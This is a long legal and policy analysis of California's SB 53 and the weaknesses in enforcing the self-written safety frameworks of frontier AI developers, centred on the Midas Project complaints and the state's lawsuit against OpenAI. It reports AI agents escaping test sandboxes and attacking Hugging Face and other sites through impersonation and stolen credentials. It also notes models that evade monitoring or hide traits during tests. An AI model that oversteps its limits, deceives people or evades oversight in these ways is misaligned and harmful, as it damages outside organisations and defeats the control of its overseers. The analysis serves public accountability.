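Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, pays informants whose original information leads to penalties of more than $1 million. They receive between 10% and 30% of the money collected. The SEC also bars companies from impeding reports to it, including through confidentiality agreements. An employee of an AI developer could seek a reward for reporting that a company had misled investors about safety, but not for reporting a breach of SB 53 alone. Neither SB 53 nor Grassley's bill offers rewards.

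The best-known evidence that rewards work is *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), a study by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales of fraud at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare, where informants can often claim a share of money recovered for the government, but only 14% in other industries. The study found no sign that rewards led to more frivolous lawsuits. Healthcare also differs from other industries in other ways, so rewards may not explain the whole gap. Of the employees whose names became public, 82% said that they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had seen their duties change significantly. Most of the years studied came before Sarbanes-Oxley, so this figure is weak evidence of how well modern protections work.

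California could not simply copy the SEC's scheme, because SB 53's fines are too small to fund it. The maximum fine for a single violation is $1 million, and the SEC pays informants only when sanctions exceed that amount. Without that threshold, a 30% share of the maximum fine would be $300,000, less than a sixth of what Kokotajlo stood to lose. The state would have to collect the maximum fine for seven violations before an informant's share exceeded $2 million, and the informant would receive nothing if the attorney general decided not to sue.

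## Whether a developer can be held to rules it writes itself

SB 53 sets no safety threshold of its own, so each large frontier developer decides in its framework what the state can hold it to. If an employee reports a skipped test, the attorney general has a case only if the company had promised to run that test.

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires only a description of how the developer "approaches" each subject in the framework. In September 2025 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that the bill set no particular standards for these disclosures, and that developers simply had to explain "whether and how" they assess and limit catastrophic risks. The word "whether" suggests that a developer could comply by admitting that it does very little.

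### The cost of being specific

Suppose one developer writes in its framework, "Before every release, outside experts will test the model's ability to help make biological weapons, and we will not release a model that scores above 60%." Another writes, "We assess biological risks as appropriate and release models when the remaining risk is acceptable." The state needs a release date and a test record to prove that the first developer broke its promise. To prove a breach by the second, it has to persuade a judge that skipping such a test was not "appropriate".

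Even if the two companies do the same testing, the first runs a much greater legal risk. If the state has a 30% chance of making the first company pay and a 3% chance with the second company's vaguer wording, the expected fine for one violation at the maximum penalty is $300,000 for the first and $30,000 for the second. These percentages are only illustrations, but the second company lowers its expected fine without spending anything.

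Even a careful company can break a precise rule. Anthropic's (2026) public history of its Responsible Scaling Policy includes an October 2024 review of the policy's first year. The company had finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. Some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and the tests in one area were not designed to establish the safety margin the policy required. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, extended the deadline to six months, and concluded that its policies needed more flexibility. The policy was voluntary, so admitting the lapses carried no fine. If a company made the same mistakes under an SB 53 framework, each could be a violation, and its published review would be evidence against it.

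The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, by contrast, sets criteria that a signatory's framework must meet. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May 2026, serves both that code and California's SB 53. OpenAI promises to draft and carry out a remediation plan if it finds that it has not followed the European code, but it makes no such promise for SB 53.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) grades the commitments companies made in twelve frameworks. The researchers, from the group SaferAI, scored the frameworks in December 2025 against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, Cohere scored lowest, at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%,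 so the difficulty of the science doesn't fully explain the low scores.

| Part of risk management | Median score | Score from combining the companies' best practices |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions, and most used phrases like "may consider" for major steps such as pausing development. The study concludes that such vague commitments make it hard to predict what a company will do or to tell afterwards whether it kept them. It adds that SB 53 fines developers for violating their own frameworks, "though what constitutes a violation remains legally unclear".

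One caveat to the grades is that SaferAI's own researchers had proposed the standard behind the criteria. Another is that the study checked only whether a commitment appeared in the text, not whether it was good or whether the company kept it. A low score doesn't mean a framework is illegal, because SB 53 requires much less than the study's criteria. The twelve frameworks date from before the law took effect, so fear of SB 53's fines can't explain their vagueness. Grading the frameworks companies have since written for the law would be a better test of whether liability makes them vaguer.

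### Which promises the law can reach

OpenAI and Anthropic now each have two sets of safety commitments. Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for California's SB 53, while its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. OpenAI names its Frontier Governance Framework as its framework under SB 53 and says it meets "baseline legal requirements". OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework still sets out the company's own approach to the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond the law.

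A company can therefore make its most demanding promises in the document that the state can't directly enforce. In the 15 April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promises to "halt further development" of any model that reaches a "Critical" level of hacking ability until the company has specified adequate safeguards. A model at that level could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. The Frontier Governance Framework describes the same ability in almost the same words, as Tier 3 for cyber offence, but doesn't mention a halt. There, OpenAI promises only not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable" levels, and OpenAI decides what is acceptable.

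The difference became important in September 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its Astra model was the first to meet the Critical threshold. The company said the model needed stronger safeguards during development as well as before release. If a developer broke a promise to halt that was only in its voluntary policy, the state would need a legal basis other than the developer's duty to follow its framework.

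### Changing the rules before a release

A developer can change its framework without anyone's approval. It must publish and justify a material change within 30 days, but the statute sets no standard for the justification, so a developer could write that its rivals test less.

Suppose a developer has promised four weeks of outside testing, and a rival announces a competing model. On 1 March the developer cuts the testing to one week. It releases its model on 8 March and publishes the new framework on 30 March. Read literally, the 30-day rule allows this, although the public believed the old promise still applied when the model came out.

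The attorney general could answer that only a published framework counts, because the statute requires the developer to both publish and follow its framework. On that reading, the developer would have to post the looser version before relying on it, which might take only an afternoon. Either way, it can lawfully weaken its framework before a release, but it can't use a later amendment to erase a breach of the version in force at the time. It would also risk making a misleading statement if it told customers on 8 March that it had followed its published framework.

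OpenAI gives itself the full 30 days to publish material updates. Its legal department oversees changes to the framework, and board committees receive the material ones. Anthropic promises to publish each new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy on or before the day it takes effect, though that promise is voluntary too. The company issued five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Most of the changes after the February rewrite were small, and some made the policy stricter. In April, for example, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company alongside the board, the power to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports.

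An earlier revision came eight days before a release. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the security standard for its more dangerous models so that the standard no longer required protection against theft by sophisticated insiders. On 22 May it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under that standard. Anthropic said the threats it had in mind did not warrant such protection. SB 53 was not yet law, but it would have allowed the change.

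Stelling and colleagues found that companies had sometimes weakened their commitments without a clear justification. SB 53 now requires large developers to justify such changes. The state can't reject a developer's justification, but journalists and watchdogs can compare the old and new commitments and ask why the company changed them.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Some companies say in advance that they may change their safeguards because of what a competitor does. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to lower its requirements if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capabilities without comparable safeguards. OpenAI could do so only in that area, and only after rigorously confirming the facts and judging that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to announce the change, keep its safeguards "more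 protective" than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when OpenAI introduced it.

These conditions require OpenAI to stay more protective than its rival, but they don't set a minimum standard. If the rival had almost no safeguards, OpenAI could meet that requirement while doing very little. The test of overall risk also becomes easier to pass once a careless rival has made the world more dangerous. In a less noticed passage that doesn't require a public announcement, OpenAI tells its internal Safety Advisory Group to consider the risk from other companies' models whenever the group decides whether safeguards are sufficient.

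Anthropic's promises depend on its competitors in a different way. Under version 3.4 of its policy, in force since 8 July 2026, its promises to delay a model still apply only when Anthropic is clearly in the lead or its competitors are careful too. If a single competitor adopts a much better safeguard at a reasonable cost, Anthropic will make "a significant effort" to match it, but won't necessarily delay. None of these commitments covers a close race against a careless rival, when the pressure to cut corners is greatest. In such a race, Anthropic would still have its company plan and could choose to pause.

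thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that the February rewrite broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. GovAI worried that other companies would use it as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, but thought it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep promises it would not follow in practice.

A conditional promise can still support caution. In the two-firm example, each firm earns $100 million if both test and $70 million if both skip testing, but a firm that skips while its rival tests earns $140 million. Suppose one firm promises to test as long as the other does. If it can see the other skip in time to skip testing too, the other earns $70 million instead of $100 million, and so does better by testing. But a company seldom knows how thoroughly a rival has tested a model before the rival releases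 it, and by then the rival has its lead. Anthropic concedes that in many cases it won't have enough information to tell whether its conditions apply.

Conditions also make a promise harder to enforce. To prove that OpenAI had wrongly used its clause, the state would need evidence about another company's safeguards. OpenAI left the clause out of its Frontier Governance Framework, so its promises under SB 53 don't expressly depend on what rivals do. But a company that decides for itself what risk is "acceptable" can still take its competitors into account. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could weaken standards across the industry.

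### The complaint over GPT-5.3-Codex

The Midas Project's February 2026 complaint concerned GPT-5.3-Codex. This was the first model that OpenAI treated as having High hacking ability, but the company said in its *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* that it had no definitive evidence the model had reached that level.

For a model with High hacking ability, the Preparedness Framework requires safeguards against misalignment, or a model acting against its developer's intentions. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place.

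OpenAI replied that it was confident that it had complied. It said the watchdog had misread the framework, though it also called its own wording "ambiguous". It said the extra safeguards were necessary only when a model combined High hacking ability with long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. Its tests had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex, and its Safety Advisory Group agreed. The company acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy and relied on indirect tests.

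The Midas Project answered that an earlier and less capable OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for autonomous work, and that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode said the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me". The attorney general's office told Fortune it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws, but would not confirm or deny an investigation.

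The wording of OpenAI's framework partly supports each side. The framework sets out its rules in a table that lists risks in one column and required safeguards in another. The phrase about long-range autonomy appears in the risk column, but the safeguards column requires protection against misalignment without that condition, which favours the Midas Project. However, the table requires that protection for "large-scale internal deployment", so releasing the model to customers would not by itself prove a breach. An investigator would need to know how widely OpenAI's own staff had used it. The framework also accepts a model's lack of autonomy as a possible argument that it is safe from misalignment.

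Courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it, but they tend to read an ambiguous penal law in the defendant's favour. No court has decided which approach applies to a framework that a company writes and the state enforces. If courts read ambiguity in the company's favour, unclear drafting will protect it.

### The missing risk tiers

In September the Midas Project made a second complaint, this time about the framework OpenAI had written for SB 53. The framework describes four kinds of risk: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the company had committed to place each new model in one of three risk tiers for each kind.

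The watchdog alleged at least three violations, because OpenAI had published no tiers for its GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. It emphasized loss of control, which OpenAI's agents had demonstrated in July by attacking Hugging Face. OpenAI again said it was confident in its compliance. It had assessed the models under its Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach, and said the newer document explains how its practices fit specific legal requirements. But the Preparedness Framework doesn't assess loss of control as a category, according to the Midas Project.

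OpenAI's promise is less firm than the article suggests. The company wrote that it uses tiers "where appropriate and practicable". It set no tiers for harmful manipulation and warned that most of its tiers for loss of control were exploratory. For cyber offence, the complaint may be mostly about labels, because OpenAI publicly rated Astra as Critical, which has almost the same definition as Tier 3.

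The omission is harder to explain for loss of control. OpenAI states in its framework that it currently estimates the severity and probability of this risk, and that it reviews the tiers for each category when deciding whether to accept the remaining risk. The results of such an assessment also belong in the transparency report. OpenAI appears either to have assessed Astra's tier for loss of control and left the result out of its report, or to have skipped a step described in its framework.

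OpenAI's best answer may be that it reported the substance under another heading. The alignment section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers tests that tempt the model to misbehave and the limits of monitoring it. A judge would have to decide whether this section amounts to a summary of the assessment without a tier.

Publishing a tier would not settle how dangerous the model is, because a developer could publish a reassuring tier that the state would struggle to disprove. OpenAI's Tier 2 for loss of control describes a model that can reliably evade detection, even when its developer monitors its written reasoning. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) note that a model hiding a trait during tests can leave the same record as a model without it. They argue that a developer can satisfy the letter of a law by vouching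 for itself while outsiders have no way to check. Their paper wrongly lists civil penalties among the things California dropped when it replaced SB 1047 with SB 53, but that mistake doesn't affect the argument about testing.

By early December 2026, no court had ruled on either of the Midas Project's complaints. If a court accepted the second complaint and counted one violation for each model, the maximum fine would be $3 million.

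### What the ban on false statements adds

Defenders of SB 53 can reply that public promises still constrain a developer, because the law separately punishes materially false or misleading statements. This ban is broader in one respect than the duty to follow a framework, because it covers any statement about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, including one about a voluntary policy. If a company falsely announced that it had halted work on a dangerous model, the state could sue even if the company had never promised a halt in its SB 53 framework.

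But breaking a promise doesn't make the promise a false statement. A developer may honestly plan in March to run a test and drop the plan in June. To prove a false statement, the state would have to show that the company never meant to run the test, or that it later claimed to have run it. SB 53 helps the state by requiring large developers to say in each transparency report what they did to fulfil their frameworks.

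Legislators added the ban's good-faith exception to meet opponents' concerns. To qualify, a statement must be both honest and reasonable. An executive who says a test was run, knowing it wasn't, is not acting in good faith, and one who believes it was run but never checked may not be acting reasonably. A company that relied on sensible tests and expert advice would probably qualify even if it later turned out to be wrong. OpenAI could argue that its claim that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy qualifies, since it relied on several indirect tests and its advisers' judgement.

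The good-faith exception applies only to statements. If a court found that OpenAI had misread its own framework and left out a required safeguard, an honest and reasonable misreading could excuse the company's public claim to have complied, but not the missing safeguard, because the duty to follow the framework has no such exception. The court might still treat the violation as less severe and set a lower fine because the company had acted honestly.

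Like the duty to follow a framework, the ban is easiest to enforce against specific claims. If a developer ran thirty tests but says it ran forty, an employee or an internal record can disprove the claim, whereas a claim to have tested "extensively" is much harder for the state to disprove. The transparency report leaves less room for vagueness, but a developer that promised few assessments may have few results to report.

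## Whether attorneys general will sue, and under which law

A developer pays no penalty, even for a breach that the state could easily prove, unless an attorney general sues. California brought its first major case against a frontier developer less than four months after OpenAI revealed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. That is fast for a state lawsuit, but Attorney General Rob Bonta based the case on laws much older than SB 53.

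### From the attack to the lawsuit

Other states acted before California. On 3 August 2026 a coalition of 15 states demanded answers from OpenAI about the attack, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). Three weeks later Alabama's Attorney General announced a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence, in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

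California's formal investigation became public in early September. By then more than a dozen states had joined Alabama's, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises a Politico report. Bonta said his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start". He was also watching whether the wider industry complied with state law on consumer protection, antitrust, data security, privacy and civil rights. Shopifreaks' summary does not list SB 53 among these laws.

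California Attorney General Bonta served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On the same day, OpenAI said it had sent incident notices to 100 outside organisations (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). Some notices covered cases in which its models had bypassed an organisation's security or might have disrupted an online service.

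The state sued 47 days later, on 16 November, in San Francisco Superior Court. The defendants are the for-profit company, OpenAI Group PBC, and its nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation. Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards, while assuring the public that it tested them in secure environments under constant oversight. He cites the more than 80 losses of control that he says OpenAI admitted to his office. He also alleges that the company never set up the continuous monitoring its own Preparedness Framework called for, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026).

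Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his inquiry. He says the company "failed to substantially comply" with the September subpoena and withheld details of other incidents it knew about.

OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the state seemed to be singling out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said OpenAI had published independent reports on the attack, strengthened its safeguards and engaged "constructively" with Bonta's office. Defendants in California normally have 30 days to respond after receiving a lawsuit, so OpenAI's formal answer was not due before mid-December.

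The lawsuit may get the state some of the evidence that the subpoena did not. Each side in a civil case can demand documents and question witnesses under oath, and a judge can penalise a party that refuses. But the state needs enough evidence to sue before it can use those powers. The Hugging Face attack was public, so Bonta had that evidence. He would have had much less if OpenAI had quietly skipped a safety test.

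### Why SB 53 is not in the caption

The caption of the California Attorney General's complaint cites the Unfair Competition Law and section 3494 of the Civil Code, which lets public officials act against a public nuisance, meaning conduct that endangers or obstructs the public at large.

The remedies also suggest that the state is not suing under SB 53. It wants civil penalties of $2,500 against each defendant for each violation, according to Headwaters Wire. That is the maximum under the Unfair Competition Law, not SB 53. *Vinyas's Shortform* (Vinyas, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, summarizes the unfair-competition case in three parts: creating a public nuisance, deceiving the public, and developing powerful models without safeguards to match. None of the three depends on SB 53. Bonta could still cite the act to support his argument, or add a claim under it later.

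Published accounts of the lawsuit do not explain Bonta's choice, but SB 53 would have been awkward to use for several reasons. An official from Cal OES had already told legislators that the attack fell below the act's reporting threshold. If Bonta had sued OpenAI for failing to report it, the company could have quoted that state official in its defence.

SB 53's duty to follow a framework may not cover the monitoring promise that Bonta says OpenAI broke. The promise comes from the Preparedness Framework, but by July the company had named another document, the Frontier Governance Framework, as its framework under the law. To win a penalty, the state would have to find a similar promise in that document or persuade a judge that the older one also counted. OpenAI has called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach, which would help the state argue that it counted.

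SB 53's ban on false statements covers only statements about catastrophic risk and, for large developers such as OpenAI, about compliance with their own frameworks. It also has a good-faith exception. Under the Unfair Competition Law, the state has to show only that a statement was likely to deceive the public, not that OpenAI meant to mislead anyone.

The limited remedy may have mattered most, because SB 53's penalty section allows only monetary penalties and Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change how it tests its models.

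The attorney general could still use the two laws together. California courts generally let the state treat a violation of another law as an "unlawful" business practice under the Unfair Competition Law. If a developer broke its framework, the attorney general could therefore seek an injunction under that law, even though SB 53 does not mention one. No court has ruled on this combination. If courts accepted it, developers would face much more serious consequences for breaking their frameworks.

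By early December 2026, SB 53 had been in force for eleven months, and no lawsuit seeking its penalties was publicly known. The state can collect them only through a civil action, which is normally public, so a secret penalty is unlikely. Forlini reported the Midas Project's September allegation that OpenAI had broken its framework, but no public case had followed. Eleven months is too short to show that the state is unwilling to use the act. The state sued Johnson & Johnson, for example, more than three years after the agreement to pause the time limit for suing. But developers still have no ruling on what counts as a violation of SB 53 or how a court would count multiple violations.

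### What the state has to prove

| Claim | What the state must show | What a court can order |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair Competition Law: deception | Statements or conduct likely to deceive the public | Injunction, surrender of profits, up to $2,500 per violation |
| Unfair Competition Law: unfairness | Developing powerful models without matching safeguards was unfair | The same |
| Unfair Competition Law: unlawfulness | The conduct broke another law, in this case the law of public nuisance | The same |
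| Public nuisance | Substantial and unreasonable interference with the health, comfort or property of many people | Abatement, meaning steps to end the nuisance |
| SB 53 penalty section (not in the caption) | Breach of a duty under the act | Up to $1 million per violation |

Deception is probably the easiest claim to prove, because the state can start with what OpenAI published. If the company promised constant oversight of its tests, its admission that it learned of the attack from Hugging Face is strong evidence against it. OpenAI can answer that it never hid the danger, and Bonta himself says the company has warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. Those warnings help him show that OpenAI could have foreseen the attack, but they make it harder for him to argue that the public did not know about the risk.

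In a more novel part of the deception claim, Bonta also counts the agents' own tricks, such as impersonation and the use of stolen credentials, as deceptive acts by OpenAI, according to Vinyas. The complaint calls the break-in "OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face". A judge would have to decide whether a company is responsible for a fraud that its software committed and no employee ordered. If so, every developer that runs agents would have a strong financial reason to contain them, whatever it promised in its framework.

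A ruling on unfairness is harder to predict because California courts have used several tests for it in consumer cases. Under one, the judge weighs the conduct's harm against its usefulness. OpenAI could argue that testing how well a model can hack is necessary for safety, and that its methods were normal for the industry. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) notes testimony to Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they are testing. A common practice can still be unfair, but a judge may hesitate to condemn one company for it.

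Under a stricter test, the conduct must offend a policy that the legislature has written into law. Bonta could point to SB 53's findings about catastrophic risk, while OpenAI could reply that the legislature studied those risks and chose disclosure over minimum standards. A defence that SB 53 permits the conduct looks weak. California courts will not use the Unfair Competition Law to punish conduct that another statute clearly permits, but SB 53 does not permit a developer to let its agents attack other companies, and it leaves duties under other laws in place.

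California's nuisance sections date from 1872 and cover acts such as blocking a river or a public square. A public nuisance must affect a whole community or a considerable number of people, so an attack on one company might not qualify. Bonta therefore relies on a series of incidents, including attacks on code databases, public information websites and foreign governments' health databases. OpenAI's 100 notices may help him show how many organisations its agents affected. OpenAI can argue that those incidents are over and that it has since improved its safeguards, so there is no nuisance left to abate.

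Abatement can cost far more than civil penalties. In a case that began in 2000, California cities and counties accused paint manufacturers of creating a public nuisance by promoting lead paint for homes. The trial judge ordered three companies to pay $1.15 billion into a fund for making the homes safe. In 2017 an appeal court limited the order to older homes, and in 2019, after 19 years of litigation, the companies settled for $305 million. It is unclear what an equivalent fund would pay for in OpenAI's case. It might cover the cost of securing systems that the company's agents entered or might enter, because Bonta argues that the public shouldn't have to pay for protection from the company's experiments.

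The state also wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from the conduct. Unlike a fine, this remedy takes away whatever a developer gained by neglecting safety. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face were being tested and brought in no money, so the state would have to show that unsafe testing let OpenAI release a model sooner or spend less, and then calculate the benefit. That would be difficult even with the company's full cooperation.

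The civil penalties depend on how the court counts violations. The maximum for the two defendants together would be $88 million if it counted each of the 17,600 hacking actions as a violation, or $400,000 if it counted 80 losses of control instead.

### Why a court order can cost more than a fine

An injunction could require OpenAI to have outside experts approve its test environments, have people monitor the riskiest tests, and report every escape to the state. If the company had to stop training its most capable models until it met those conditions, the delay could cost far more than any likely penalty. In the earlier example of a company the size of OpenAI, delaying a new model for a week reduced profit by about $96 million, and at that rate a 13-week delay would cost about $1.2 billion.

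OpenAI has already shown that it can pause training. According to the complaint, it announced a pause for its most capable models on 25 September and ended it on 1 October. OpenAI chose when to end that pause, but under an injunction a judge would decide when training could resume, and a company that disobeyed could be held in contempt of court.

An injunction is also harder to treat as a business expense. A developer can set aside $1 million for a possible fine and carry on as before, but it can't pay a court for permission to ignore an injunction.

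The main weakness of this remedy is delay. A final order after trial could come years after the attack, by which time OpenAI would probably have replaced the models involved several times. The state could ask for a preliminary injunction, which applies while the case continues, but it would have to persuade a judge early on that it was likely to win. Judges may be reluctant to halt a major company's research on disputed technical evidence. An order also has to say clearly what the company must do, so it would have to define a secure sandbox rather than just tell OpenAI to test its models safely.

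A settlement may be more realistic. OpenAI could agree to specific safeguards and an independent monitor to end the case. California would then have an outsider with the right to check a developer's work, which SB 53 does not provide. But the settlement would bind only OpenAI, and its rivals could keep testing under their own rules.

### Who has the staff and the motive to sue

One case now tests Stanford Law School's warning about a bottleneck in the attorney general's office. The complaint lists eight state lawyers besides Bonta. They have to learn how AI agents escape from sandboxes while facing a defendant that can afford as many lawyers and experts as it wants. While they work on this case, they have less time to pursue another developer over a missing safety test.

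The state also depends on outsiders for technical knowledge. METR and Redwood Research, not a government laboratory, investigated the attack from inside OpenAI. Duball notes, citing The Wall Street Journal, that the company later fired three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with independent evaluators. One of the three said they had been the contact for METR and Redwood. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information and broken its policies. Whoever is right, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell evaluators, whose reports are among the best evidence available to a state.

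Bonta appears willing to sue. Attorneys general in most states, including California, are elected, and an AI that attacks another company is easy to explain to voters. Six days after suing, Bonta told readers of his weekly newsletter that "OpenAI put growth and speed ahead of safety", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). The interest comes from both parties, as Bonta is a Democrat and the attorneys general of Iowa, Alabama and Florida are Republicans.

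The same incentive may discourage attorneys general from pursuing breaches that draw little attention. Leaving a risk tier out of a transparency report has no visible victim, and a lawsuit over the omission would be hard to explain and might fail. California's elected officials also have reasons to stay on good terms with an industry that employs many of their voters. An attorney general who sues after a public disaster gives developers more reason to avoid disasters than to run every test they promised.

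On the day Bonta served the subpoena, Cheng (2026) reported in *Rob Bonta* that the attorney general said his team was "looking very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic. He has authority over OpenAI that he lacks over most of its rivals, because a nonprofit controls the company and the attorney general oversees charities in California.

He had begun using that power well before the attack. In January 2025, The Markup's *California Is Investigating OpenAI’s Conversion To a For-Profit Company* reported that he had asked how OpenAI planned to move assets out of its nonprofit. Later that year, he and Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, wrote to OpenAI's board that its restructuring plan was "subject to review", according to Kelley Drye's *Too Much Chatter?* They eventually cleared the plan. Shopifreaks reports that Bonta's approval came with a binding security agreement that included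 an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model.

If OpenAI broke that agreement, Bonta might be able to enforce it without proving a violation of SB 53 or a nuisance. But California can't put the same pressure on every developer. Google and Meta have no charitable parent, so the state could not demand the same committee from them as a condition of restructuring. The agreement also gives Bonta a personal stake in the case, since he approved OpenAI's new structure about a year before accusing the company of putting growth ahead of safety.

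Developers also face lawsuits from attorneys general in states without a frontier AI law. At least eight states were already suing OpenAI when California did, over claims that ChatGPT harms children and gives adults dangerous advice, according to Boone. Florida's suit of 1 June 2026, like California's, relies on consumer protection and public nuisance law, and it adds negligence and other claims. It seeks up to $10,000 per violation and names five OpenAI companies and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as defendants, according to PPC Land (2026). The Florida Attorney General wants to hold Altman personally liable, which could influence an executive more than a fine the company pays.

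These cases raise the chance that some state will sue after a visible harm. But none of the claims that Boone and PPC Land describe is about whether OpenAI followed a plan for limiting catastrophic risk.

### New York's new office

New York is setting up a permanent regulator as well as relying on its attorney general. From 1 January 2027, the Department of Financial Services will have an office devoted to large frontier developers and funded by them. Because its officials will work only on these companies, they can start asking questions without waiting for a scandal. They can also compare developers' frameworks and notice when one company stops reporting something that the others still do.

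The office's power to add reporting requirements may prove its most useful. The think tank AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) favours mandatory transparency partly because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can, and a fixed list of reportable incidents can become outdated in the same way.

The new office will have much less power over AI developers than its parent department has over financial firms. In 2022 the department imposed a $30 million penalty on the cryptocurrency business of the trading company Robinhood, partly for weak cybersecurity. The new office can only charge developers $1,000 a day for missing or false disclosure statements, and must leave more serious breaches to the attorney general.

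Developers must comply from 1 January whether or not the office has written any rules. New York agencies normally must allow at least 60 days for public comment on a proposed rule, so a rule proposed in December 2026 could not become final until February 2027 unless the department used an emergency procedure. The office can't divide its costs among developers until it knows who they are, so the department may have to hire the first staff before any fees arrive. Examiners trained to inspect banks will not necessarily know whether a test for biological weapons risk was any good, so it will matter whom the department hires first.

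When the office does refer a case, New York's attorney general will have a choice similar to Bonta's. The RAISE Act provides for capped penalties, while an older statute, section 63(12) of the state's Executive Law, lets the attorney general seek an injunction and the surrender of profits from a business that repeatedly breaks the law. A single skipped test might not be enough for a case under section 63(12), but a developer that ignored its framework in release after release could face claims under both laws.

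## Whether the rules hold for every competitor and will last

A developer that delays a model to comply with the law can lose customers to a rival that the law doesn't cover, or one that expects the law to disappear before a court can act. The law reduces this risk only if it covers the developer's serious competitors and looks likely to last.

### How rivalry lowers safety

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013) gives a simple model of this problem, in which n teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

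A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins. If e is 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself, and all choose the same level of safety. Each then wins with probability 1/n. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to the team, so the cut gains it εse/μ. The cut also makes its AI more likely to fail if it wins, which costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, at

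s = μ/(en)

or at complete safety if μ is at least as large as en. The table shows the result when μ is 1.

| Number of teams | Safety when enmity is 1 | Safety when enmity is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

More rivals and more enmity both lower safety. A larger μ raises safety, because cutting corners helps less when ability decides most of the race. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* warns that companies in such a race could keep cutting corners until winning was barely worth it, even with the advantages of being first.

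Armstrong and colleagues also found that information can make the race more dangerous. If two teams with full enmity know each other's capabilities, and μ is again 1, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%, because a team with a narrow lead cuts safety precautions to stay ahead. SB 53's transparency reports could have this effect if they show developers how close their rivals are. But they could reassure a developer that its rivals are taking precautions, a benefit the model leaves out.

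The model in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) has no regulator, but one is easy to add. Under the paper's formula, with full enmity, each team's expected payoff is the chance of avoiding disaster divided by the number of teams. Two teams that choose a safety level of 0.5 therefore expect 0.25 each. If a regulator forces both up to 0.8, each expects 0.4, neither falls behind the other, and the chance of disaster drops from 50% to 20%.

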